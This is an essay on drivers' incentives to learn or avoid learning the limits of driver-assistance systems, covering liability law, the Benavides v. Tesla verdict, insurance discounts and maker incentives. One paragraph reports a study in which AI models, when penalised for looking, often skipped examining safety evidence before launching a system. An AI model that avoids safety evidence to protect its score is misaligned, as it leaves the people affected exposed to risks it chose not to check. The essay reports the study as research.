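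Whether a driver gains by learning depends on how much the knowledge helps prevent crashes. If it didn't help at all, learning would raise the driver's expected cost by $150, because the driver would face more blame without being any safer. On the Swedish test track, more than a quarter of the drivers who took the class still crashed. If informed drivers did face more blame, a driver who expected a lesson to help that little would have more reason to avoid it.

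The formula also assumes that drivers bear the full cost of their own injuries. If they could instead recover part of it from the maker, and their share of the blame reduced this payment too, the injury would count toward their cost only in proportion to that share. The expected costs in the second row would become $210 without learning and $252 with it, so drivers would no longer gain by learning. Compensation does not undo an injury, however, so most drivers presumably want to avoid one more than this calculation implies.

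### Whether drivers could do this sum

Hardly any drivers could do this calculation for their own car. To estimate the two crash probabilities, they would have to know how often the system fails, in which conditions, and how much a warning would help, which is most of what there is to learn.

People can respond to incentives without doing any algebra, as the dictators in Frankfurt did when they looked less often because looking cost more. A driver might likewise have a vague sense that it is better not to know. Grossman's experiment is evidence against careful calculation, because changing the default changed behaviour a great deal while the payoffs stayed the same.

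Drivers who underestimate the danger may not learn even if they have no strategic motive to avoid it. The driver in the second row gains $50 from learning, but if this driver believes that both crash probabilities are a tenth of their true values, the gain seems to be only $5, which is less than most people would want for spending an hour with a manual. About a third of the owners in Carney and colleagues' study were confident but poorly informed. Owners like these may not look up the limits because they think they already know them, which isn't deliberate avoidance, since that requires suspecting that there is something to find out.

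The model also requires drivers to hold particular beliefs about the law. What matters is the share of liability they expect, even if they are wrong. With the same crash probabilities and a possible injury of $200,000, the gain from learning varies as follows:

| What the driver believes | Apparent gain from learning, before subtracting c |
|---|---|
| Ignorance halves my share, from 60% to 30% | $50 |
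| The maker will pay for all the damage to others | $80 |
| I will bear 60% whether or not I knew | $200 |

Only the belief in the first row gives the driver a reason to stay ignorant in order to escape blame. That belief may be wrong, because the actual shares depend on legal doctrine, and a court may be no more lenient with a driver who ignored the manual. Drivers who have never thought about the question have no such reason, and neither do drivers who expect their insurance to cover the damage to others, because they would pay little of it whatever their share.

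The owner surveys by Mason and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues tested what people knew about the systems' functions and limits. The scores do not measure beliefs about liability, so they cannot show how many drivers hold the belief on which the model depends.

### Direct evidence from drivers

None of the studies cited here tested for wilful ignorance in drivers. Grossman and Hua mention evidence from outside the laboratory, for example on aid to refugees and environmentally conscious behaviour, but driving is not among the settings they name. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) give examples of art collectors who ignore where a work came from and managers who avoid information about misconduct in their own companies. Drivers might avoid information in a similar way, but these examples do not show that they do.

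Owners told Mohammad and colleagues why they were unsure what equipment their car had, and these reasons come closer to explaining why drivers don't learn. Owners who were wrong about their equipment tended to mention lack of use and lack of information, which fit a lack of effort or opportunity better than a fear of blame. However, the owners were explaining why they were unsure, not why they hadn't found out, and people may not admit to avoiding information.

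The idea that drivers stay ignorant to escape blame is therefore a hypothesis based on an analogy with laboratory games. The analogy is weak in one important respect, because dictators who did not look risked only the recipient's money, while drivers who do not learn about their cars also risk their own lives. But the games may understate the motive, because a dictator who looked stood to lose a dollar, while an informed driver might fear losing a lawsuit.

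Researchers could separate the motives by varying them one at a time. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) did this with four AI models that had to decide whether to examine safety evidence before putting a system into use. All four always looked when doing so lost them no points and created no duties. Deducting 60 points for looking, when a successful launch earned 100, cut the rate to between 18% and 72%. When the models had to fix any problem they found, but lost no points for looking and faced no threat of a cancelled launch, the rate was between 86% and 100%.

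These results are not evidence about people, but a similar experiment would work with drivers. Researchers could offer owners a lesson on their system's limits, lasting either one minute or thirty, and tell some owners that the maker would keep a record of who had taken it. If the prospect of a record put people off even the one-minute lesson, effort could not explain their refusal. Some owners might refuse only because they dislike being tracked, so the researchers would also need to offer a recorded lesson on something harmless, such as the car's radio.

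## How the law treats what a driver knew

If an owner takes a lesson on a system's limits, the record of it could one day be used as evidence against them. California's supreme court allowed something similar in a drunk-driving case, *People v. Ochoa* (1993). Prosecutors could show that a driver who caused a fatal crash had earlier attended an alcohol awareness class, because this helped to prove that he understood the risk. After the crash, having attended the class could only hurt his case. Skipping it would not have excused him, because California judges gross negligence by what a reasonable person would have realised.

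Other rules do penalise ignorance. Most of those described below come from American law, and the details vary from state to state.

### Rules that make knowledge costly

Many American states define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a driver must be aware of a risk to be reckless about it. A driver who has read that the automated steering fails at roadworks, but keeps texting while approaching them, may therefore be reckless. One who does the same without having read it may only be negligent, which often means a lesser charge or none. Victims also usually have to prove recklessness, or something close to it, to win punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

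Assumption of risk concerns people hurt by a danger they had accepted. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, set out a version for defective products in 1965. An owner who discovered a defect, understood the danger and unreasonably kept using the product could recover nothing from the maker, but failing to discover the defect did not bar recovery. Many states have since dropped this all-or-nothing rule and instead count the choice to keep using the product toward the owner's share of the fault.

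Knowledge can also increase that share. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists a person's awareness of the risk among the factors for dividing responsibility, so two drivers who did the same thing may receive different shares. In some states, a small increase can eliminate a driver's compensation. Since 2023, an injured person in Florida who is more than 50% at fault has generally recovered nothing. A driver there with $200,000 of injuries would recover $110,000 at 45% fault, but nothing if the jury raised the share to 55% because the driver had read the manual.

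### Rules that make ignorance costly

In a negligence case, the court compares the driver with a reasonable person. Not knowing that a Level 2 car needs supervision is no defence, because a reasonable owner would have found out. In many crashes, the driver's understanding of the car hardly matters, because texting or running a stop sign is negligent regardless.

Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness against people who avoid learning a fact in order to escape liability that depends on knowing it. In a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe the fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who strongly suspects that the car cannot handle roadworks, and closes a tutorial to avoid having this confirmed, might meet both conditions. Owners who skip the tutorial to save half an hour,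 or because they feel sure they already know the car's limits, do not. The doctrine therefore does little about the most common reasons for not learning, and prosecutors would struggle to prove what an owner suspected.

Injured owners may also lose a legal claim over a poor warning if they did not read it. In Florida, someone who did not read a warning usually cannot blame the maker for wording it badly, because they would not have read a better one either. There is an exception if the maker's own failings kept them from reading it. Knowing about the danger can also defeat the claim, because a maker has no duty to warn people of a danger they already know.

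| Rule | Driver who knew of the limit | Driver who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | May be reckless for ignoring it | Usually not reckless |
| Assumption of risk | May lose some or all compensation for their own injuries | Keeps the claim |
| Comparative fault | May bear a larger share | May bear a smaller share |
| Negligence | At fault for driving carelessly | Also at fault if a reasonable driver would have known |
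| Wilful blindness | Makes no difference | Counts as knowing, if they suspected the limit and deliberately avoided finding out |
| Warnings | Cannot complain that nobody warned them | May be unable to complain about a warning they did not read |

The penalties for knowledge apply only after a crash, so a driver who uses the knowledge to prevent one avoids them. They probably matter least when the driver was looking at a phone, which is careless whether or not the driver understands the system. They could matter more when an attentive driver chose to use the system somewhere it was likely to fail. It is unknown how much juries add to a driver's share for knowledge, so the doubling assumed in the earlier example of a driver deciding whether to learn may be far too large.

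### What George McGee knew

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, involves several of these rules. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to a jury, describes the crash and the driver's testimony in detail.

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping that Autopilot would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was using it on a two-lane rural road a few miles from home. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The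 car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake.

McGee testified that he knew before the crash that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for driving safely. But he believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and he thought of it as a "copilot". At the trial he said, "I trusted the technology too much", according to Michigan Public (2025).

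The owner's manual warned drivers never to depend on the car's automatic braking to avoid a collision. It also said that the automated steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, although the car let McGee use it on this road. He testified that he had never looked at the manual, and that he would probably still have expected the car to stop if he had read it. Some drivers on the Swedish test track similarly waited for the car to act even though they had taken a class.

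He had learned far more about the attention monitor. In about three months, he received 23 lockouts (the court's order calls them "strikeouts"). He frequently got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On his last trip, he had received one lockout and was one chime away from another. According to Tesla, the car detected his hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, so he was apparently meeting the hands-on-wheel requirement while he looked for his phone.

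### How his ignorance affected the case

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury could find McGee did not fully understand that danger. She compared him to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but believes the copilot can step in.

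Bloom also had to consider what an ordinary buyer would know, regardless of what McGee believed. The evidence included Tesla's publicity and a survey the company commissioned in Germany. Only 47 of the 675 drivers surveyed (7%) thought that the car could drive itself, but the survey did not establish how many of the others made McGee's subtler mistake of expecting the car to prevent crashes.

McGee had not read the manual, which would normally have defeated the claim that its warnings were inadequate. Bloom let the jury consider the claim because the victims' expert, the engineer Mary Cummings, testified that the electronic manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen. Tesla could not rely on the messages on the display at this stage either. They told drivers to pay attention but did not mention the risk of injury or death, so Bloom regarded them as instructions rather than warnings.

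The victims had a stronger case against Tesla because McGee had not learned the car's limits. If he had read and understood the manual, Tesla could have argued that he already knew the danger. McGee had settled with the victims separately and so was not a defendant at this trial, which means the ruling does not establish whether his ignorance would have reduced what he owed them.

Tesla's knowledge, on the other hand, counted against it. Bloom allowed the jury to consider punitive damages partly because US crash investigators had recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla could have done so but did not. A maker that studies how drivers misuse its system may therefore create evidence against itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm supporting Tesla, argues that studying misuse and improving the product should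 protect a maker from punitive damages. If courts accepted this, makers would have less to fear from studying misuse.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. It gave no reasons for the percentages, so nobody can tell how much of McGee's 67% came from what he knew and how much from the phone, the speed or the stop sign.

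In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

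The parties disagree on which compensation figure Florida's cap on punitive damages multiplies by three. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that it is Tesla's own share, $42.57 million. Bloom used the full $129 million that the jury awarded before dividing the blame, which puts the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive damages awarded. The brief also argues that the US Constitution may allow no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation.

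| Possible outcome | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |
| Court rules that Tesla is not liable | None | None |

Tesla's supporters rely heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court's February 2025 decision about another fatal Autopilot crash. The court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom replied that the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

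The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no decision has been reported since.

### A driver prosecuted after using Autopilot

Criminal cases show more directly what happens to the driver. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The Associated Press described the case as apparently the first American felony case against a driver using a widely available partial automation system.

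At a hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel. The car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Riad later pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

The case shows that using Autopilot does not protect a driver from prosecution. But Riad's plea avoided a trial, so no jury decided whether he understood the system's limits or how much that mattered. *Ochoa* suggests that prosecutors could have used any evidence that he understood them at trial. His ignorance would have helped him only if a reasonable driver might have shared it.

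### Germany and Britain

German and British law go further than American product-liability cases in setting out what a driver must do when a car is allowed to drive itself. Neither country's rules for such cars change the duties of a driver using a Level 2 system.

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving. A driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system is on, but must stay alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without delay when the system prompts them to. They must also do so when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer exist.

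The second duty combines actual knowledge with a standard of reasonableness. Suppose a maker has excluded roadworks from its system's operating conditions, but the system fails to detect some and issues no takeover request. The driver looks up from a phone and sees the cones. A driver who knows about the exclusion recognises at once that they must take over, but one who doesn't may assume that the car can handle the roadworks. The second driver is also at fault if the need to take over was obvious. Because the Act permits the system only for its intended use, a court may expect drivers to have learned what that use is. It is less clear what should be obvious to a driver whom the law allows to read while the system drives.

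German drivers are fairly well protected financially. The car's registered keeper, usually the owner, is liable to victims regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Criminal penalties for negligently injuring or killing someone may therefore give drivers a stronger reason to learn how the system works than the cost of compensation does.

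Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies less on the driver's judgement. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the company behind the system is accountable to the regulator. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as being fit to drive. When the car issues a takeover request, it must keep driving for a set period while the user prepares. When that period ends, so does the immunity, and a user who has not responded can then be liable as a driver.

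The law commissions whose 2022 report led to the Act decided against requiring users to respond to hazards unless the car issues a request. A British user who sees the cones may therefore wait for that request. A user who steers around them without one becomes the driver and is legally responsible for what happens next, so the immunity could discourage a knowledgeable person from intervening. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

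| What a Level 3 driver might learn | Legal reason to learn it in Germany | Legal reason to learn it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is on | Strong: looking away is legal only while it is on | Strong: immunity applies only while it is on |
| Where the system fails | Fairly strong: the driver must act when the need is obvious | Weak: the driver may wait for a request |
| How to respond to a request | Strong: the driver must take over without delay | Strong: immunity ends if the driver does not respond in time |

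British compensation rules also give drivers some reasons to learn. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer first pays people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. But the insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the car whose injury was wholly due to their own negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. A policy may also exclude or limit cover for an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was critical to safety. An owner therefore gains nothing by ignoring an update notice, since "ought to have known" covers those who did not read it.

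### Blaming drivers for crashes they could hardly avoid

Jurors and judges also bring their own ideas of blame to these rules. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The paper concluded that leaving safety standards to juries might be too lenient on manufacturers.

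A 2022 experiment by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people make allowance for the difficulty of taking over from automation. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver most (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*).

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews this research and adds that people have blamed even the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

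If people blame occupants for what they should foresee, they may blame a driver more for having studied the system's failures, but they may also blame a driver for not bothering to. These experiments do not show which effect is stronger, which matters more than the overall level of blame to a driver deciding whether to learn.

The results are also an imperfect guide to what happens in court. Participants judged short descriptions, without hearing from experts or discussing the case with other jurors. The *Benavides* jury heard weeks of evidence and did blame the driver more than the maker, as the experiments would predict. But McGee could easily have avoided his crash. He acknowledged that if he had been looking, he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The jury also judged Tesla harshly enough to order it to pay $200 million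 as punishment.

### The case for making the maker pay

Makers can learn about rare failures much more easily than drivers can. If a system fails once every 10,000 miles and 100,000 cars each cover 30 miles a day with it on, the maker could see about 300 failures a day, while a single driver may see none in a year. The maker can also change every car at once.

Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims in *Benavides*, said Tesla could have disabled the automated steering for a week after three lockouts, explained to drivers why each lockout had occurred, or restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as General Motors did with Super Cruise. Each of these measures would have affected McGee even if he had never opened a manual.

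The Chamber replies that McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and that nobody should expect a maker to insure the public against every misuse. The victims' experts also conceded that he might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. These are good reasons not to claim certainty about McGee's case, but they are weaker as an argument against any liability, because a design that makes drivers less attentive can cause crashes even if nobody can identify which ones. Bloom accepted that a crash may have more than one legal cause.

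The Chamber argues more broadly that large verdicts discourage innovation. It says the jury faulted Tesla for not adding safeguards to a system the company could have left out altogether, so other carmakers may omit such systems and more people will die. That conclusion depends on the systems saving lives. There is a good case that automatic emergency braking does, but US crash investigators said in 2026 that hands-free driving does not improve safety. A verdict that discouraged automated steering but not emergency braking might lead to few additional deaths. The Chamber is more persuasive on design trade-offs, since a car that brakes for more hazards beside the road will also brake for some that do not exist, and the car behind may hit it.

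If makers paid for all the damage to others, drivers would no longer increase their own liability by learning how the system works. They would also have one less reason to be careful, although they would still fear injury and prosecution. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that makers should compensate people injured by highly automated cars, regardless of fault, once such cars make up a quarter of all cars on the road. Their proposal suits cars that need no supervision, but at Level 2, where the driver must supervise, it would make the maker pay even for drivers who ignore 23 lockouts.

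### The case for sharing liability

Splitting liability between the maker and the driver gives both a reason to prevent crashes, but a fixed split can make that reason too weak for each of them. Suppose a better camera costs $80 per car and cuts expected crash damage from $300 to $100. A maker that always pays a third of the damage saves only about $67 by fitting the camera, which is less than the camera costs, even though it prevents $200 of harm.

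Comparative fault can correct this if fitting the camera clears the maker of fault. The maker then saves $100, its full third of the original $300, and the camera costs less than that. The same reasoning applies to a driver who can avoid blame by watching the road. This works only if courts can judge reasonably well what each party should have done. The Chamber doubts that juries can, because a safeguard that was rare in 2019 looks ordinary by the time of the trial. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by what was technically possible when the product was made, though jurors may find that hard.

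Sharing blame can also discourage learning if the driver's share rises with knowledge. Courts could avoid this by expecting every driver to know what a clear and accessible warning would have taught them, whether they read it or not. Reading the warning would then not increase a driver's blame, and it might prevent the crash. One objection is that few people read manuals, so the rule would punish many drivers without teaching them much. It would be fairer if makers had to explain the important limits where drivers will see them, such as in a short lesson before the system first switches on. The Chamber says that adding warnings about obvious risks leads people to ignore all warnings, which is a reason to include only the limits that drivers tend to get wrong.

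Some legislators want to reduce the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited it and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026).

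## How money affects what drivers learn and what they are taught

A lawsuit costs a driver or a maker money only after a crash, while insurance premiums, sales commissions and subscription fees matter every month. Many of these payments depend on people buying or using a system, whether or not they understand it.

Money could keep a driver from understanding an automated driving system in three ways. The driver may choose not to learn, a dealer or maker may fail to teach, and a maker may withhold information. A salesperson who doesn't know about one of the system's limits will fail to teach it without withholding it, so a customer's ignorance of that limit is not evidence that anyone hid it.

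The table labels an incentive "measured" if someone has measured its effect on what drivers learn or what others tell them. It is "documented" if a contract, price, rule or official finding shows that the incentive exists, but nobody has measured that effect. It is "inferred" if even the claim that it exists rests mainly on reasoning.

| Who | Claimed incentive | What it might lead to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
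| Driver | Having already paid for the system | Choosing not to learn | Inferred |
| Driver | The convenience of relying on it | Choosing not to learn | Inferred |
| Driver | Insurance that pays for damage to others | Choosing not to learn | Documented |
| Driver | Cheaper insurance for automated miles | More use without more learning | Documented |
| Dealer | Pay for selling but not for explaining | Failing to teach | Inferred |
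| Maker | Subscription revenue, and executive pay tied to it | Failing to teach | Documented |
| Maker | Sales gained by overstating what a system can do | Failing to teach | Inferred |
| Maker | Fewer crashes to report if it collects less data | Choosing not to learn | Documented |
| Maker | Keeping crash details from competitors and the public | Withholding information | Inferred |
| Maker | Recalls, punitive damages and safety ratings | Safer design and better teaching | Documented |
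| Maker | Reputation | Safer design and better teaching | Inferred |

None of them is measured.

### What drivers have paid for and rely on

A driver who has spent thousands on a system may not want to hear that it fails at roadworks. BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option, and Tesla long sold Full Self-Driving for a single payment. Tesla planned to end those sales on 14 February 2026, according to InsideEVs, leaving a $99 monthly subscription. A subscriber who learns something disappointing can cancel, so past spending should affect subscribers less than people who paid in full upfront.

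Spending can also make people more curious about what they bought. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a California lawsuit in which Tesla owners say the company persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work. These owners did not avoid bad news about their cars, but people who sue are unlikely to be typical of owners in general.

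Convenience is a more plausible reason not to learn about a system's limits, because some drivers who learned of them would have to give up a lot of driving. Carscoops retells a New York Times interview with Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. A driver in her position who learned that the car's cameras also have trouble in poor visibility might have to stop driving after dark. That is a reason to avoid the information, but there is no evidence that McBride or anyone else has done so because of it.

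### Insurance that absorbs the loss

Most drivers have insurance that would pay for the damage they do to others. Economists call the loss of caution that results from being insured "moral hazard". Lemonade, an American insurer, tells Tesla owners that their cover and claims work the same way whether they or the software was driving.

The earlier example of a driver deciding whether to learn shows how large the effect could be. Learning cut the yearly probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.0006, which saved an expected $120 for a driver liable for 60% of the damage whether or not they learned. If insurance instead pays for all of the damage, and a crash costs the driver only $3,000 in higher premiums, learning saves an expected $1.20.

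Insurance also removes the financial penalty for learning. The driver whose share of the blame doubled after learning expected to lose $30 without insurance, but with it gains $1.20 too, as long as the insurer raises premiums equally for both. Insurance therefore gives drivers little financial reason either to learn or to avoid learning. They still risk injury and prosecution, and the costs of a serious crash can exceed the limit of a cheap policy.

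### Discounts for automated miles

Some insurers now charge less when the software is driving. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*, published by Tesla, describes two versions of this for customers of Tesla's own insurance arm, one of them a discount of up to 10% on certain kinds of cover. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* reports that drivers qualify once the system has driven 1% of their miles and get the full discount once it has driven 50%.

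The other version works through a score from 0 to 100, which Tesla uses to set the next month's premium. Under the current formula in Tesla's *Safety Score*, every mile with the system on scores 100:

Overall score = p × 100 + (1 − p) × M

Here p is the share of miles driven with Full Self-Driving on, and M is the driver's score for the other miles. A driver with a manual score of 80 who uses the system for 90% of miles gets an overall score of 98. If this driver learns that the system has trouble in heavy rain and so reduces its use to 70% of miles, the score falls to 94 and the premium rises. A driver with a manual score of 100 keeps an overall score of 100 even with the system off.

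Only one part of the formula concerns supervision. A forced disengagement, Tesla's term for a lockout, multiplies the predicted number of collisions by 1.18. If one lockout counts as 1 in the formula, it lowers an otherwise perfect day's score from 100 to about 96.6. But it affects only the manual score, which Tesla averages over up to 30 days. For someone who drives the same distance every day, 90% of it with the system on, one lockout lowers the overall score by about a hundredth of a point. George McGee, the driver in the *Benavides* case, had about eight lockouts a month, which would lower the hypothetical driver's score by less than a tenth of a point.

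The formula does exclude the first five seconds after the system switches off, so a driver who takes over and brakes hard within that time does not lose points for it.

Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) lists Texas, Illinois and Virginia among the states where automated miles score 100. Nine other states where Tesla sells insurance, including California and Florida, do not use this scoring.

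Lemonade offers a larger discount, 50% off the price of each mile driven with the system on, with no minimum use. EMARKETER's *Lemonade's Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* reports that the policy is on sale in Arizona, Oregon, Indiana and Colorado.

| | Tesla's discount | Tesla's score | Lemonade |
|---|---|---|---|
| How drivers earn it | A larger share of automated miles | A larger share of automated miles, or better manual driving | Any automated mile |
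| What they get | Up to 10% off certain cover | A lower premium | 50% off those miles |
| Stated penalty for lockouts | None | Very small for frequent users | None |
| Stated reward for understanding the system | None | None | None |

All three reward use, which could prevent crashes even if drivers learn nothing, provided they drive more safely with the system than without it. Lemonade cites Tesla's own figures as evidence that they do. One of Lemonade's pages reports 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* instead reports seven times fewer major collisions, or about 86% fewer. The discount is 50% in both cases, including on highways, where a 14% reduction in crashes would justify a much smaller discount. Electrek notes that critics consider Tesla's safety data potentially misleading.

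Even if the figures are right, they measure how the software and the driver supervising it perform together. Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said the cars still require "a skill level from the driver", but his company charges skilled and unskilled supervisors the same rate for an automated mile. If informed drivers catch more of the software's mistakes, their premiums subsidise those of less informed drivers.

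Insurers pay for crashes, so they would have a good reason to reward those drivers if they could identify them, but they may not have the data. In 2024, brokers and claims adjusters told Canadian Underwriter, for its article *How drivers learn to ignore autopilot systems*, that they had little claims data linking overreliance on automation to more accidents.

The discounts may also be too small to change much. According to EMARKETER, owners of electric cars pay an average of $3,159 a year for insurance. Ten per cent of that is $316, and Tesla's discount would usually be worth less because it applies only to some types of cover. A subscription costs $1,188 a year, so the discount gives drivers a reason to use a system they already have, but little reason to buy one. Neither company's terms show whether drivers responded by using the system more or by using it in worse conditions.

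### What dealers gain by explaining

Many American car salespeople earn commission, and they earn no more of it by giving a lesson to a customer who has already signed the contract. Suppose a salesperson sells 12 cars in a 180-hour month and earns $300 on each. Giving every customer a half-hour lesson would take six hours, enough time to sell another 0.4 of a car on average. The lessons would therefore cost the salesperson $120 a month in lost commission, or $10 per customer.

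These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published figures on how long dealers spend explaining driver assistance or how their pay affects it. The Boston interviews showed that many salespeople explained these systems badly, but did not establish whether commission was the reason. Some salespeople may not know the systems' limits. If so, paying them for the time they spend explaining would achieve little without training.

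Dealers have some reasons to explain these systems well. A customer who cannot work a system may complain or buy the next car elsewhere. In 2026, CBT News, an outlet for car dealers, told its readers to expect more questions about the limits of Ford's BlueCruise and to be ready to explain the driver's role. But a good explanation of how to switch the system on would satisfy many customers without teaching them where it fails.

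If the example is roughly right, a maker could remove the dealer's incentive by paying the dealer $10 or $20 for each completed lesson. Tesla could act more directly because it sells its cars itself.

### Subscriptions and executive pay

A maker that charges by subscription has to persuade its customers every month to keep paying. Basenor's *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award* gives 1.28 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026. This is the best available count, but it comes from a vendor's blog, which is a weak source. At $99 a month each, those subscriptions would bring Tesla about $1.5 billion a year, though some subscribers may be on other terms.

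If a compulsory lesson on the system's limits led 2% of these customers to cancel, Tesla would lose about $30 million a year. The *Benavides* verdict will cost $243 million if it stands, so the lesson would pay for itself if it prevented one such verdict about every eight years. The 2% is a guess, and nobody outside Tesla can make this comparison accurately, because most crash cases end in settlements for undisclosed amounts.

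Subscriptions could also encourage makers to teach drivers honestly. Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study lost trust when nobody had warned them of problems, so a maker that depends on monthly renewals should want to warn customers of failures they will soon see. It has much less commercial reason to mention a failure that the average subscriber will not meet for years.

Musk's pay depends partly on the number of subscribers. In a summary of his 2025 award, the pay consultancy Meridian (2025) lists 10 million active subscriptions among the goals he must reach to receive the maximum of 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years. At today's price, that many subscriptions would bring in almost $12 billion a year. The summary lists no goal for crashes or drivers' understanding.

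The award's maximum payout also requires Tesla's market value to rise from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion, which a series of fatal crashes could prevent, so the award is not a reason to keep drivers ignorant. The goals are on record, but any effect on what Tesla teaches its customers is inferred. InsideEVs' *Tesla Needs You To Use Full Self-Driving* presents the insurance discount as a way to win subscribers. That reading of Tesla's interests is reasonable, though Tesla's pages describe the discount only as a benefit to customers.

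### Advertising

Two-thirds of transport specialists surveyed by Economist Enterprise believed that advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). The survey covered over 1,000 people working in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems.

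Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the survey. A company that sells mechanical parts might welcome the finding that people are a bigger danger than mechanical faults. The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show that advertisements misled anyone.

Some advertising seems to invite people to rely on a system for abilities they lack. Carscoops reports that Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said the system let him go wherever he wanted. The company called the system "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". The man may well be a capable driver who benefits from assistance. But someone with failing eyesight could take the post to mean that the car will make up for their poor vision, when a Level 2 system needs a driver who can see the hazards it fails to detect.

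The experiments on names and descriptions found that emphasis can change what people believe even when every statement is accurate. Makers have a financial incentive to overstate only if doing so also sells more cars, which is a separate question. They presumably think it does, since they could choose plainer names.

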